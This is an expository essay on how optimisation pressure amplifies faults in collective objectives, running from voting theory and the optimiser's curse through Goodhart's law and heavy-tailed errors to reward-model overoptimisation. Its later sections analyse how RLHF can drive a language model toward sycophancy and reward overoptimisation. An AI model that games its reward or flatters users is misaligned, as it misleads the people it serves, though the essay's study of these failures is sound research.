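# How optimisation pressure amplifies faults in a collective objective

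## What a collective objective is, and what changes when it is maximised

A collective objective is a rule that combines many people's preferences into one ranking of outcomes, or one score for each outcome. Elections use such a rule, as do economists who compare policies by their total benefit. The study of these rules, social choice theory, goes back to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. Computer scientists have since built collective objectives into software, often without realising it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) surveys auctions, ranking systems and language models whose training already pools many people's preferences.

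Some writers on AI risk argue that a collective objective becomes dangerous when a powerful system maximises it. They say a rule that gives tolerable results in a town vote may give terrible ones when an AI system searches an enormous range of possible actions for the one that scores highest. The argument is as much about the rule as about the AI system, and a town vote is enough to introduce the rules.

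### One budget, three rules

Five residents of a small town have money for one project: a park, a clinic or a bus service. The table gives each resident's utility from each project, which is a number measuring how good that project would be for them. The figures are fictional.

| Project | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Eve | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 23 | 1 |
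| Clinic | 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 32 | 2 |
| Bus service | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 22 | 4 |

Add up the utilities and the clinic wins with 32. Put the projects to a vote in pairs and the park wins, since Ana, Ben and Carla prefer it to the clinic and also to the bus service. Look only at whoever fares worst and the bus service wins, because it leaves nobody below 4. Each method is an aggregation rule, a formula or procedure that takes in everyone's preferences and returns a collective result. Where the result is a ranking or score of outcomes, economists speak of a social welfare function. (Arrow used the term for rules that work from rankings alone; it has a wider sense here.)

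The rules disagree even though nobody in the town has lied or made a mistake, because they use different parts of the table. The majority vote doesn't take into account how much each person gains or loses. When the park replaces the clinic, Ana and Ben gain 2 each and Carla gains 5, while Dev and Eve lose 9 each. If every voter had the same stake, majority rule would also produce the highest total utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. With unequal stakes, the total is highest when each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake, a result the encyclopedia credits to Brighouse and Fleurbaey. With those weights, the clinic beats the park by 18 to 9.

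### What the numbers have to mean

A majority vote needs only ordinal preferences, the order in which each person ranks the options. A sum needs cardinal preferences, which also show how much more a person prefers one option to another. For Ana, the gap between the park and the clinic (2) is twice the gap between the clinic and the bus service (1).

Cardinal preferences alone are not enough to add utilities across people, because the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary. Ana's numbers could be multiplied by ten, to 70, 50 and 40, without changing her ranking or the relative gaps between her options. But the sums would then be 86 for the park, 77 for the clinic and 58 for the bus service, so the park would win. To choose between the two scales, somebody has to make an interpersonal comparison of welfare, a claim about how a unit of Ana's utility compares with a unit of Dev's.

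The worst-off rule depends on comparing levels of welfare, while the sum depends on comparing units. If all of Carla's numbers rise by 10, the sum still favours the clinic, because every project's total rises by the same 10. But the worst-off rule now picks the clinic instead of the bus service, because Carla was the worst off under the clinic and the lowest figure there is now 5.

Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", and he worked only with rankings. He then proved that with three or more options, no rule that uses rankings alone can meet five conditions together: it must accept any combination of individual rankings, always return a complete and consistent ranking, follow unanimous preferences, compare two options only by how people rank those two, and have no dictator. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, think the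 most promising escape is to use richer information about welfare, including comparisons between people. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) concedes that theorists have refuted a narrow reading of the claim that social choice needs such comparisons, but defends a broader one. Adding up people's utilities does require comparing them. Whoever tells a machine to maximise total utility also sets, knowingly or not, an exchange rate between Ana's satisfaction and Dev's. In a town of five, a bad rate changes where a park goes. In the extreme case of a utility monster, a being that gains enormously from every resource, maximising the sum gives it nearly everything.

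### The amplification argument

In outline the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Every aggregation rule ranks some bad outcomes highly.
2. Ordinary politics rarely puts such outcomes on the ballot, and other institutions obstruct them when it does.
3. A powerful optimiser searches for whatever ranks highest, among far more options than any ballot holds, and can carry out what it finds.
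4. Therefore faults that do little harm in ordinary politics decide the outcome when a powerful optimiser maximises the same rule.

The optimiser applies more optimisation pressure than the ballot does. Optimisation pressure is how hard a process selects for a high score, which depends on how many options it can reach and how far up the ranking it goes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a related measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the number of all possible outcomes, and converts the fraction into bits by taking the base-two logarithm of its inverse. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example in which the second-best of eight outcomes is in the top quarter, which is 2 bits. The best of the town's three projects comes to about 1.6 bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome to about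 20. Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that the figure depends heavily on which outcomes are counted as possible, and that it leaves out how many trials the search took. These objections are fair, but the amplification argument relies only on the rough idea.

Some invented numbers show how the premises combine. Suppose that one possible plan in a million is horrible, and that the rule ranks every horrible plan above all the others. A council that draws three plans at random for its ballot has a three in a million chance of including a horrible one. A search through a million random plans has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and a search through ten million has a 99.995 per cent chance. The rule and the voters' preferences are the same in each case. Real councils screen out horrible plans before anybody votes, whereas an optimiser selects for high scores, so the real difference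 is probably larger.

The argument depends on the horrible plans outranking *all* the others. If some decent plan ranks higher still, a harder search improves the outcome, because it finds the decent plan instead of a horrible one. The first premise is therefore too weak as it stands. The argument holds only if a bad outcome ranks highest among those the optimiser can reach, and establishing this requires examining particular rules and populations.

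Arrow's theorem, which often comes up in this connection, shows that five conditions on a rule for combining people's preferences conflict. Nothing follows from it about how bad the top-ranked outcome is. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, nonetheless infer from it that any attempt to optimise collective welfare must embed contradictions and exclusions. The theorem's reach is also limited, because rules that meet all the conditions exist if we allow comparisons of welfare levels or units between people (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

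A result by the economist Amartya Sen comes closer. An option on a ballot is a candidate or a project, and most of its consequences are left open. For a planner who ranks whole states of society, each option includes everything that happens to everyone. Two such options might differ only in whether one man sleeps on his left side or his right. No town holds a vote on that, but the planner's rule has to rank the two options, and the man's neighbours may have preferences between them. Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can accept all possible preferences, avoid ranking options in a circle, follow every unanimous preference, and also leave at least two people one private choice each. Critics reply that the last condition is a poor account of what a right is. Even so, when an optimiser works from complete descriptions of the world, its rule also covers private life, which is easy to miss when the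 options are a short list on a ballot.

### What keeps the faults small in an election

Most of the protection that citizens enjoy against a faulty voting rule comes from outside the rule.

- A ballot has few options. Parties, committees and officials have usually dropped the outrageous ones long before polling day.
- Enforcement costs something. Thomas Cederborg, in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, observes that a narrow majority with only a faint wish to persecute everyone else will not vote for a policy that would lead to civil war.
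- Courts and constitutions limit what the winners may do. Voters mostly choose people for offices with defined powers, and other bodies can block them.
- Votes recur, so this year's losers may win the next one.
- Change is slow. Sornette and his co-authors argue that incompatible goals have coexisted for so long because feedback took decades, because social, economic and political life were partly separate, and because institutions were sluggish. Failures often stayed local.

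Repeated votes provide a check in theory because majority preferences can run in a circle, as Condorcet noticed. If a third of the voters rank three options *x*, *y*, *z*, another third *y*, *z*, *x*, and the rest *z*, *x*, *y*, then two thirds prefer *x* to *y*, two thirds prefer *y* to *z*, and two thirds prefer *z* to *x*, so any winner can lose to another option. Miller (1983) pointed out in *Pluralism and Social Choice* that the patterns of preference which pluralist political scientists credit with keeping democracies stable are essentially the ones that make majority choice unstable, though theorists usually treat this instability as a defect. *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (Miller, 1992) links such cycles to the question of permanent winners and losers. Where no majority is secure, a defeated group has a reason to keep taking part. An optimiser that counts preferences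 once and then acts irreversibly removes that reason.

Cederborg objects that people judge a voting rule by how it behaves with all these restraints in place, then propose it for a machine that would face none of them. His standard example is a bloc of 51 per cent with a mild preference for hurting the other 49. It is unclear how many of the restraints an advanced AI would remove. Sornette and colleagues interpret history but do not measure how much the old frictions contributed, and a system that had to act through existing governments and courts would leave several of them in place.

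### Measurement error and rule fault

Suppose the town clerk, copying out the table, writes 11 instead of 1 for Eve's utility from the park. The park's sum rises to 33 and beats the clinic's 32. This is a measurement error, a gap between a person's real preferences and the preferences recorded in the objective. The town can correct for it by asking Eve again, checking the copy, and putting less trust in surprising figures. Searching through many options makes such errors worse because of the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the top-scoring option to have a score that is too high by mistake.

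If the town corrects the slip and holds a majority vote instead, the park still wins, and Dev and Eve each lose 9. A more careful survey would not change that. If the loss were large enough to make the outcome unacceptable, the town would have a rule fault, which is a feature of the aggregation rule that makes it rank an unacceptable outcome highly even when preferences are recorded perfectly. The remedies for a rule fault are to change the rule, exclude some options, or search less hard.

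As a learning system finds out more about people, it should make fewer mistakes about what its formal objective requires, but it gains no reason to depart from that objective where the designers defined it badly. Yudkowsky has argued more generally that powerful optimisation of a formal target tends to find outcomes that score higher on the target than on what the designers cared about, and that better knowledge of the world does not remove this discrepancy.

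Cederborg applies this idea to rules for groups. He assumes each proposal has a flawless record of what every person wants, then looks for the failures that remain. He finds them in rules borrowed from other settings, such as elections or one person's deliberation between moral theories, where the same flaw was harmless. Cederborg and Chi's *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* concludes that lessons from voting theory and bargaining theory need fresh study before anyone relies on them for an AI system. The argument is largely Cederborg's. Chi writes that she has not thought deeply about many of the points and disagrees with some details.

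Calling an outcome a rule fault requires a standard other than the rule's own ranking. That standard cannot be the will of the group, because Cederborg's view seems correct that people who disagree have no single will until somebody chooses a way to settle their disagreements, and the aggregation rule is that choice. The complaint has to come from individuals, or from a moral judgement about what should be allowed to happen to them. This leaves rule faults open to dispute in a way that the clerk's slip is not, since a convinced utilitarian can check the sum and deny that anything has gone wrong, even if others find the outcome monstrous.

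People also disagree about whether anyone would give a powerful AI a collective objective. This has already happened in a weak form. An and Du report that training a language model on people's comparisons of its answers is close to using the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option points according to its rank. (With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, the town's park and clinic tie at 11, so whoever wrote the tie-break rule determines the winner.) Giving such an objective to a system that acts on its own would be a much larger step. One commenter on Cederborg's post thought this unlikely for the first highly capable systems, because an AI that follows instructions is easier to build and its makers would rather it served their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg replied that an instruction-following system could be an intermediate step, and that a coalition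 of governments that had used one to enforce a pause in AI development might later choose a collective objective as one of the few goals all its members could accept. The commenter agreed with most of this but thought a pause too unlikely to be worth planning for.

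## Selecting on error in an aggregate score

The town clerk made one slip in fifteen figures, but a planner who scores thousands of options will make many, so the option with the highest score is more likely to be one that was overrated. Two decision analysts, James Smith and Robert Winkler, named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. The harm it does depends on how the errors are distributed and who shares them.

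### How far the winner is overestimated

Suppose a planner estimates the value of *n* options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased, so the errors on any one option would average zero over repeated measurements. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the planner should expect the chosen option to be worth no more than its estimate, and usually less. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the measurements, so the error on that option averages zero. The chosen option's error therefore averages zero or more.

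Smith and Winkler calculated the size of the error for options that all have the same true value and whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The winner is then the option with the largest error, which averages 0.85σ with three options and 1.54σ with ten.

For large *n*, the largest of *n* normal errors is near σ√(2 ln *n*). The chance that one error exceeds *k*σ is very roughly e^(−*k*²/2), so about *n*·e^(−*k*²/2) of the *n* errors will exceed it. Setting that number to 1 and solving for *k* gives *k* = √(2 ln *n*).

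| Number of options | Approximation, √(2 ln *n*) | Exact average, in multiples of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26 | 4.86 |

The approximation is too high, by 40 per cent at ten options and 8 per cent at a million. Both columns grow slowly, which matters more for the amplification argument. Searching a million options instead of a thousand makes the overestimate only 50 per cent larger. If all errors were normally distributed, optimisation pressure would amplify them rather weakly.

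Equal true values are also the worst case, since real differences between options help the best one to win. With three options whose true values lie σ apart, the planner picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and overestimates the winner by 0.54σ on average. If they lie 2σ apart, the figures are 92 per cent and 0.21σ. These overestimates come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original 2006 paper gave 0.22σ and 0.05σ because of a fault in the simulation, which made the curse appear to fade faster than it does as the true values move apart.

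Positive correlation between the options' errors also reduces the overestimate. Smith and Winkler imagined two equally good options, with each estimate equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the planner picks it. If the errors always go the same way, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and its average error is zero.

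### Averaging over many people

A collective score averages over many people, so independent errors in their recorded utilities mostly cancel. Suppose the planner records the utilities of *N* people, and each record has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The error in the average then has standard deviation 1/√*N*, which is 0.01 for 10,000 people. If the planner picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good options, it overestimates that option's value by 3.24 × 0.01, or about 0.03. With a million options, the overestimate would still be only about 0.05.

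Averaging over more people does not reduce errors that they share. Suppose everyone's record for a given project also contains the same error, which varies across projects with standard deviation 0.2. A misleading description could cause this by pushing everyone's rating of that project in the same direction. The error in the average now has standard deviation √(0.01² + 0.2²), or about 0.2, and the overestimate rises to about 0.65. It would still be about 0.65 if the planner surveyed ten million people. For the independent errors alone to produce an overestimate this large, the planner would have to search more than 10⁹⁰⁰ options.

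The shared part makes up only 4 per cent of the variance of each person's error, so nobody would notice it in one person's answers. Yet because of it, the average over 10,000 people is only about as accurate as an average over 26 people with independent errors of the same size. Averaging over people does not remove an error they all share, although an error that is the same for every option cancels when the planner compares the options. Measurements of systems trained on human approval indicate roughly how large the shared part is in practice.

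The averaging reply is also incomplete because averaging shrinks real differences as well as errors. If people's tastes are unrelated, with utilities that vary by about 1 from one person and project to the next, the projects' true averages over 10,000 people will differ by only about 0.01, which is also the size of the errors. Real differences and errors are then as evenly matched as they were for one person, and half of the winner's lead is error. Averaging improves the planner's choice only to the extent that people's real preferences have more in common than their errors do.

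### When one person's error decides the total

The discussion so far assumes normally distributed errors, for which very large values are extremely rare. Some quantities, such as wealth, have heavy-tailed distributions, in which the chance of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when two independent heavy-tailed errors have a large sum, the most likely cause is one extreme error rather than two equally large ones.

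When two independent errors have a large total, normal errors tend to contribute about equally, while with heavy-tailed errors most of the total tends to come from one. If two normal errors with standard deviation 1 add up to 10, a split of 5 and 5 is about 72 billion times as likely as a split of 10 and 0. Now take two errors that each exceed *x* with probability 1/*x*², for any *x* above 1. If they add up to 100, a split of 99 and 1 is about 16,000 times as likely as a split of 50 and 50.

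The same thing happens in a large population. Suppose the error in each of 10,000 people's records exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³, and errors are then measured from their mean. Their standard deviation is under 0.9, so most records look accurate. The chance that the average is too high by 1 or more is about one in 100 million, almost always because a single record is wrong by about 10,000. With normal errors of the same spread, the chance would be below one in 10²⁰⁰⁰. A council that considers three projects will almost certainly never see such a case, but a search through a billion options would turn up about ten on average. The planner would then devote its plan to one person who looks like a utility monster but whose enormous need is a measurement error.

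Limiting the scale prevents it. If every recorded utility must lie between 0 and 10, one person can change the average of 10,000 people by at most 0.001. But the limit also truncates the utilities of people whose stakes really are extreme.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The planner maximises the measured average, which is a proxy for what the planner cares about. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Yudkowsky combines this law with the optimiser's curse in his argument about powerful optimisation of a formal target, and calls the result Goodhart's curse. It arises even if the errors average zero and nobody intends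 it.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The collective examples below are invented.

- Regressional Goodhart is the optimiser's curse again. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. The top-rated of a thousand projects is probably good, and probably not as good as its rating.
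- Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal go together in ordinary conditions and separate in extreme ones. Across every budget that a finance ministry has tried, average welfare rose with average income. The budget with the highest possible average income gives nearly all of it to a few hundred people, and the old relationship fails there.
- Causal Goodhart occurs when the planner's own action breaks the link. Contented districts send in few complaints. If the planner closes the complaints office, the number of complaints falls everywhere and nobody is any happier.
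- Adversarial Goodhart comes from other people who respond to the measure. If Ana reports a utility of 20 from the park instead of 7, its sum rises from 23 to 36 and beats the clinic's 32.

Several of these mechanisms often operate together. Averaging over more people reduces only the regressional effect, and only where the errors are independent. If a neighbourhood's residents all exaggerate for the same reason, a larger survey would not remove the shared error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, but add that options with high scores still tend to be better than the rest.

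### When a harder search still helps

The project with the highest score can be the best choice even if the score overestimates its value. Suppose the projects' true average utilities and the errors are normally distributed and independent of each other. If a project scores *s* above the mean, its true value is expected to be above the mean by *s* multiplied by the true values' share of the total variance. That product rises with *s*, so the project with the highest score also has the highest expected true value.

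If true averages and errors both have a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the shared-error case, the best-scoring of 1,000 projects will score about 0.92 above the mean and have a true average about 0.46 above it. The best-scoring of a million will score about 1.37 above the mean and have a true average about 0.69 above it. Searching more projects widens the gap between the winner's score and its true average, but raises the true average by the same amount. Yudkowsky accepts this case in his account of Goodhart's curse, and grants that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the curse applies.

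The result still holds under some dependence between goal and error. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study a goal and an error that are jointly normal and may be correlated. They prove that if the goal varies more than the error, its expected value grows without limit as selection on the proxy becomes stricter. Their formula also covers other cases. For each extra point of proxy score, the goal's expected value changes by (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) points, where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, this is minus a quarter, so stricter selection lowers the goal's expected value. But the fraction is negative only if the proxy is negatively correlated with the goal, and nobody would knowingly choose such a proxy. If the correlation is positive, stricter selection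 always raises the goal's expected value in the jointly normal case.

This is a strong reply to the claim that optimising an imperfect score must end badly. But it holds only if the joint distribution stays normal far beyond the region anyone has observed, and extremal Goodhart is a failure of that assumption.

### What heavy tails change

Suppose a proxy equals the goal plus an independent error, and only options that score above 10 are kept. An option worth 1 needs an error above 9 to pass, and an option worth 0 needs an error above 10. With standard normal errors, the better option is about 15,000 times as likely to pass. If the chance that the error exceeds *x* instead falls as 1/*x*^2.5, the better option is only 1.3 times as likely to pass, and at a threshold of 100 that drops to 1.03 times. Selection then hardly distinguishes good options from bad ones, and mostly picks those with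 large positive errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove several results about the correlation between goal and proxy among the top-scoring options. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when this correlation approaches zero, which makes further selection useless, and a strong Goodhart's law when it turns negative, which makes further selection harmful. All their theorems except one worst-case result assume that the error is independent of the goal.

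- With a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exponentially distributed errors, the correlation reaches zero and the expected goal stops rising. Further selection wastes effort without doing damage.
- With a normal goal and normal errors, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly.
- With the same evenly spread goal and power-law errors, the expected goal first rises, then falls sharply, and finally returns to the average of an unselected option.
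- With power laws for both, the proxy works very well if the error has the thinner tail. If the error's tail is thicker, the correlation turns negative.

The correlation turns negative because heavy-tailed errors exceed a higher threshold by more on average. In the example above, an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass. Such errors average 16.7, so the passing options worth 0 score 16.7 on average. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9. Such errors average 15, so the passing options worth 1 score only 16 on average. In these independent cases, harm means doing worse than a planner who stopped optimising earlier. In the third case, a planner who optimises to the extreme does about as well as one who picks an option at random, so the benefit of a good proxy is lost but the result is not catastrophic.

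For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how selective a planner can safely be. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, the planner should keep no fewer than about the top half of the options. Selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough. In one of their own examples, where both goal and error follow power laws, the rule would limit the planner to selecting no fewer than about one option in 256, but the harm appears only at about one in four million.

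Selection can do much worse than a lottery only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse options have thicker-tailed errors, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of the goal. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. The same could happen with a collective objective if the worst policies are the ones least like anything people have lived under, because surveys about those policies might produce the most extreme errors.

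Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example of dependence, in which low-value options are the most likely to have huge errors. Before selection, the options are worth 1 on average, and none can be worth less than 0. In one version, selecting only options that score above 100 reduces the expected value to about one ten-thousandth. If the tail of the error is thinner by one power, the expected value drops to about one millionth. A thinner tail makes the harm worse here, the reverse of the pattern under independence. So without independence, a planner can't judge whether more selection is safe from the thickness of the tails alone.

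It is uncertain how realistic any of these distributions is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user and underestimates how addictive the content is. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the proxy and the user's true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while the best available true score was 56,539. They describe this result as suggestive rather than compelling evidence.

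### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of a language model's answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually restrain this optimisation with a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's behaviour moves away from that of its starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this movement by averaging the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. Training maximises expected reward minus λ times this divergence, where λ is the strength of the penalty.

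Kwa and colleagues prove that keeping a trained model close to its starting model can fail as a safeguard. If the reward under the starting model is heavy-tailed, a trained model can have an arbitrarily high expected reward with arbitrarily little divergence from the starting model. The proof shifts a small amount of probability onto extremely high-scoring outputs. The more extreme those outputs are, the less divergence a given gain requires. Suppose the reward exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*². Raising the probability of outputs that score above 1,000 to one in a hundred adds about 20 to the average reward, with a divergence of about 0.08. Raising the probability of outputs that score above a million to one in 100,000 adds about the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.00015. If the extreme scores are errors and true utility is light-tailed, the trained model is hardly better than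 the starting model.

If the error and the true utility are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, expected utility under the penalty grows without limit as λ approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues find the same split between light and heavy tails when they replace the penalty with a simple cut-off score, under slightly stronger assumptions. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post on the cut-off model, assumes independence because other work had already covered cases in which pursuing one goal damages another, and because the aim was to show that optimisation can go wrong even when error and utility are unrelated. This assumption makes the heavy-tailed result more striking, but it also makes the light-tailed result less reassuring.

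The theorem about the penalty shows that bad trained models exist, but training may never reach them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty is more likely to push up both the reward and the divergence, which leaves room for real improvement. They also tested two fairly small open reward models, one on 30,000 random strings and the other on random strings and 16,000 outputs from a language model. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random strings. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings found nothing extreme enough to exploit with little divergence. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the errors were light-tailed as well. The form of the data may help, since people who compare two answers can't enter an enormous number the way a resident with an open-ended utility scale can.

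Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much stronger conclusion from the tail theorems. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can know the tail of the error or find the point at which optimisation starts to do harm. They consider the harmful regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on how far developers optimise it, though they acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. They are right that the tail is unknown, but that is just as consistent with the benign cases. The case for a limit has to rest on how bad the harmful outcomes would be and on the view that errors can grow in many directions.

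### Correcting the estimates

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler proposed that the planner state a prior, a probability distribution for the options' true values, before looking at the estimates. The planner then uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with each estimate, and chooses the option with the highest corrected value. When the prior and the errors are normally distributed, this correction, called Bayesian shrinkage, pulls each estimate towards the prior mean, and pulls less reliable estimates more strongly. If the prior and the error sizes are right, the correction removes the expected disappointment entirely.

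If every estimate is equally reliable, shrinkage lowers the forecast but doesn't change the ranking. If reliability varies, shrinkage can change which policy ranks first. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A familiar policy scores 0.3 with a standard error of 0.05, and an untried one scores 0.9 with a standard error of 0.6. Shrinkage reduces the first score to 0.28 and the second to 0.09, so the familiar policy now ranks first.

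Several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post that recommends the remedy, asked where the prior should come from. A hierarchical model is a partial answer, since it estimates the spread of true values from the whole set of options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, reports that Smith and Winkler took this approach and that an overlapping article the blogger co-wrote did the same a year later. Ben-Haim, who also doubts that planners can find the right distributions, considers a different method. The planner sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option that could still meet it despite the largest error, relative to that option's usual error. With a minimum of 0.1, the familiar policy can absorb four times its usual error and the untried one only 1.3 times. This method needs no prior, but the planner must still know how large the errors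 usually are.

Yudkowsky objects that a wide search also selects for mistakes in the prior and in the assumed error sizes, not only for mistakes in the original estimates. For example, a planner might correct the scores of 1,000 policies using the same prior as before. The planner knows that 990 of the scores have an error of 0.2. The other ten have an error of 0.6, but the planner believes it is 0.05 and so barely shrinks them. The best of the 990 has a corrected value of about 0.46 and really is worth that much on average. The best of the ten has a corrected value of about 0.92 but is worth only about 0.10 on average. The planner picks one of those ten policies about 90% of the time.

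With a million policies and the same 1 per cent mislabelled, the winner will seem to be worth about 2.3 but deliver about 0.24, when the planner could have had 0.69. The correction leaves fewer errors, but a more extensive search still finds them. Mistakes about reliability affect the choice only when they differ between policies. If the planner had misjudged every policy's reliability by the same amount, the forecast would have been wrong but the choice would have been the same.

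A planner can also measure the winner again. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends putting extra effort into testing whichever option looks best. A fresh sample gives an unbiased estimate of the winner because its errors did not affect the selection, and it would expose a record that was wrong by 10,000. But it does not correct an error that the new respondents share with the old ones. If the second survey repeats the misleading description of the project, people will overrate it again.

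## Biases that voters share

Companies that train language models on human approval depend on raters who share some tastes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues, who analysed existing comparison data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Raters may also favour long answers or a confident tone. How much a shared taste affects the trained model depends on how developers turn the raters' choices into a score and how hard they maximise it.

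### From pairwise choices to a score

Training on human feedback usually has three steps.

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. Many raters do this for thousands of prompts.
2. Developers fit the reward model, which gives every answer a single number. They adjust it until the gap between two answers' numbers predicts how often raters choose one over the other. In the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)), where *g* is A's number minus B's.
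3. Developers then maximise the reward model's score, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and they keep the highest-scoring one.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one. The fitted gap between the two answers' scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the flattering answer. The other 40 per cent of raters only make the gap smaller. With 100 raters, the measured share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and with a million it is about 0.05 points. The developers then know the gap almost exactly, but the flattering answer still scores higher.

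Now suppose the starting model flatters in 20 per cent of its answers, and the answers differ in no other way. Maximising the reward under a KL penalty of strength λ multiplies the model's odds of flattering by e^(0.41/λ).

| Optimisation | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 27% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.2 | 65% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 94% |
| Best of 3 | 49% |
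| Best of 16 | 97% |

Best-of-*n* sampling uses only the order of the scores, so the last two rows would be the same whether 51 or 99 per cent of raters preferred flattery. If the raters would, on reflection, have preferred the accurate answer, their choices contain a shared measurement error. If they really want flattery, the record is correct, but the rule turns a 60–40 split into almost constant flattery, which is a rule fault if that result is unacceptable.

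Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief. They prove that training under a KL penalty with weight λ increases sycophancy exactly when, among the starting model's answers, agreement with the false belief is positively correlated with e^(reward/λ). If optimisation is weak, this requires only that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than other answers. If it is strong, the highest-scoring answers dominate, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even when agreeing answers score lower on average.

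The size of the increase also depends on the starting model. If that model almost never endorses a false belief, the optimiser has almost nothing to amplify. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favoured agreement on a non-trivial fraction of prompts, and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. They propose penalising agreement just enough to keep sycophancy at the starting model's level, which requires developers to know which bias they are looking for.

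### The experiments with a "gold" model

Researchers need a measure of true quality to see how far optimisation can go before it does harm, but human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. Then they optimised language models of the GPT-3 generation against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

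The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues fitted two curves to the gold score:

- for best-of-*n* sampling, *d*(α − β*d*);
- for reinforcement learning, *d*(α − β ln *d*).

Here α describes the early gain and β how strongly the proxy's faults reduce it. Setting each curve's slope to zero gives its peak. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and loses all its gain at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and loses all its gain at about 2.7 times that distance.

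With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = 2, with a gold score of 1. Since the divergence, *d*², is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, reaching the peak takes about 147 samples. At 60,000 samples the score falls to 0.66, and erasing the gain entirely would take about 24 million. The decline is slow because each further step in divergence multiplies the number of samples needed. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from runs of up to 1,000 samples and then tested it on runs of up to 60,000, so the evidence for it extends beyond the data used to choose it.

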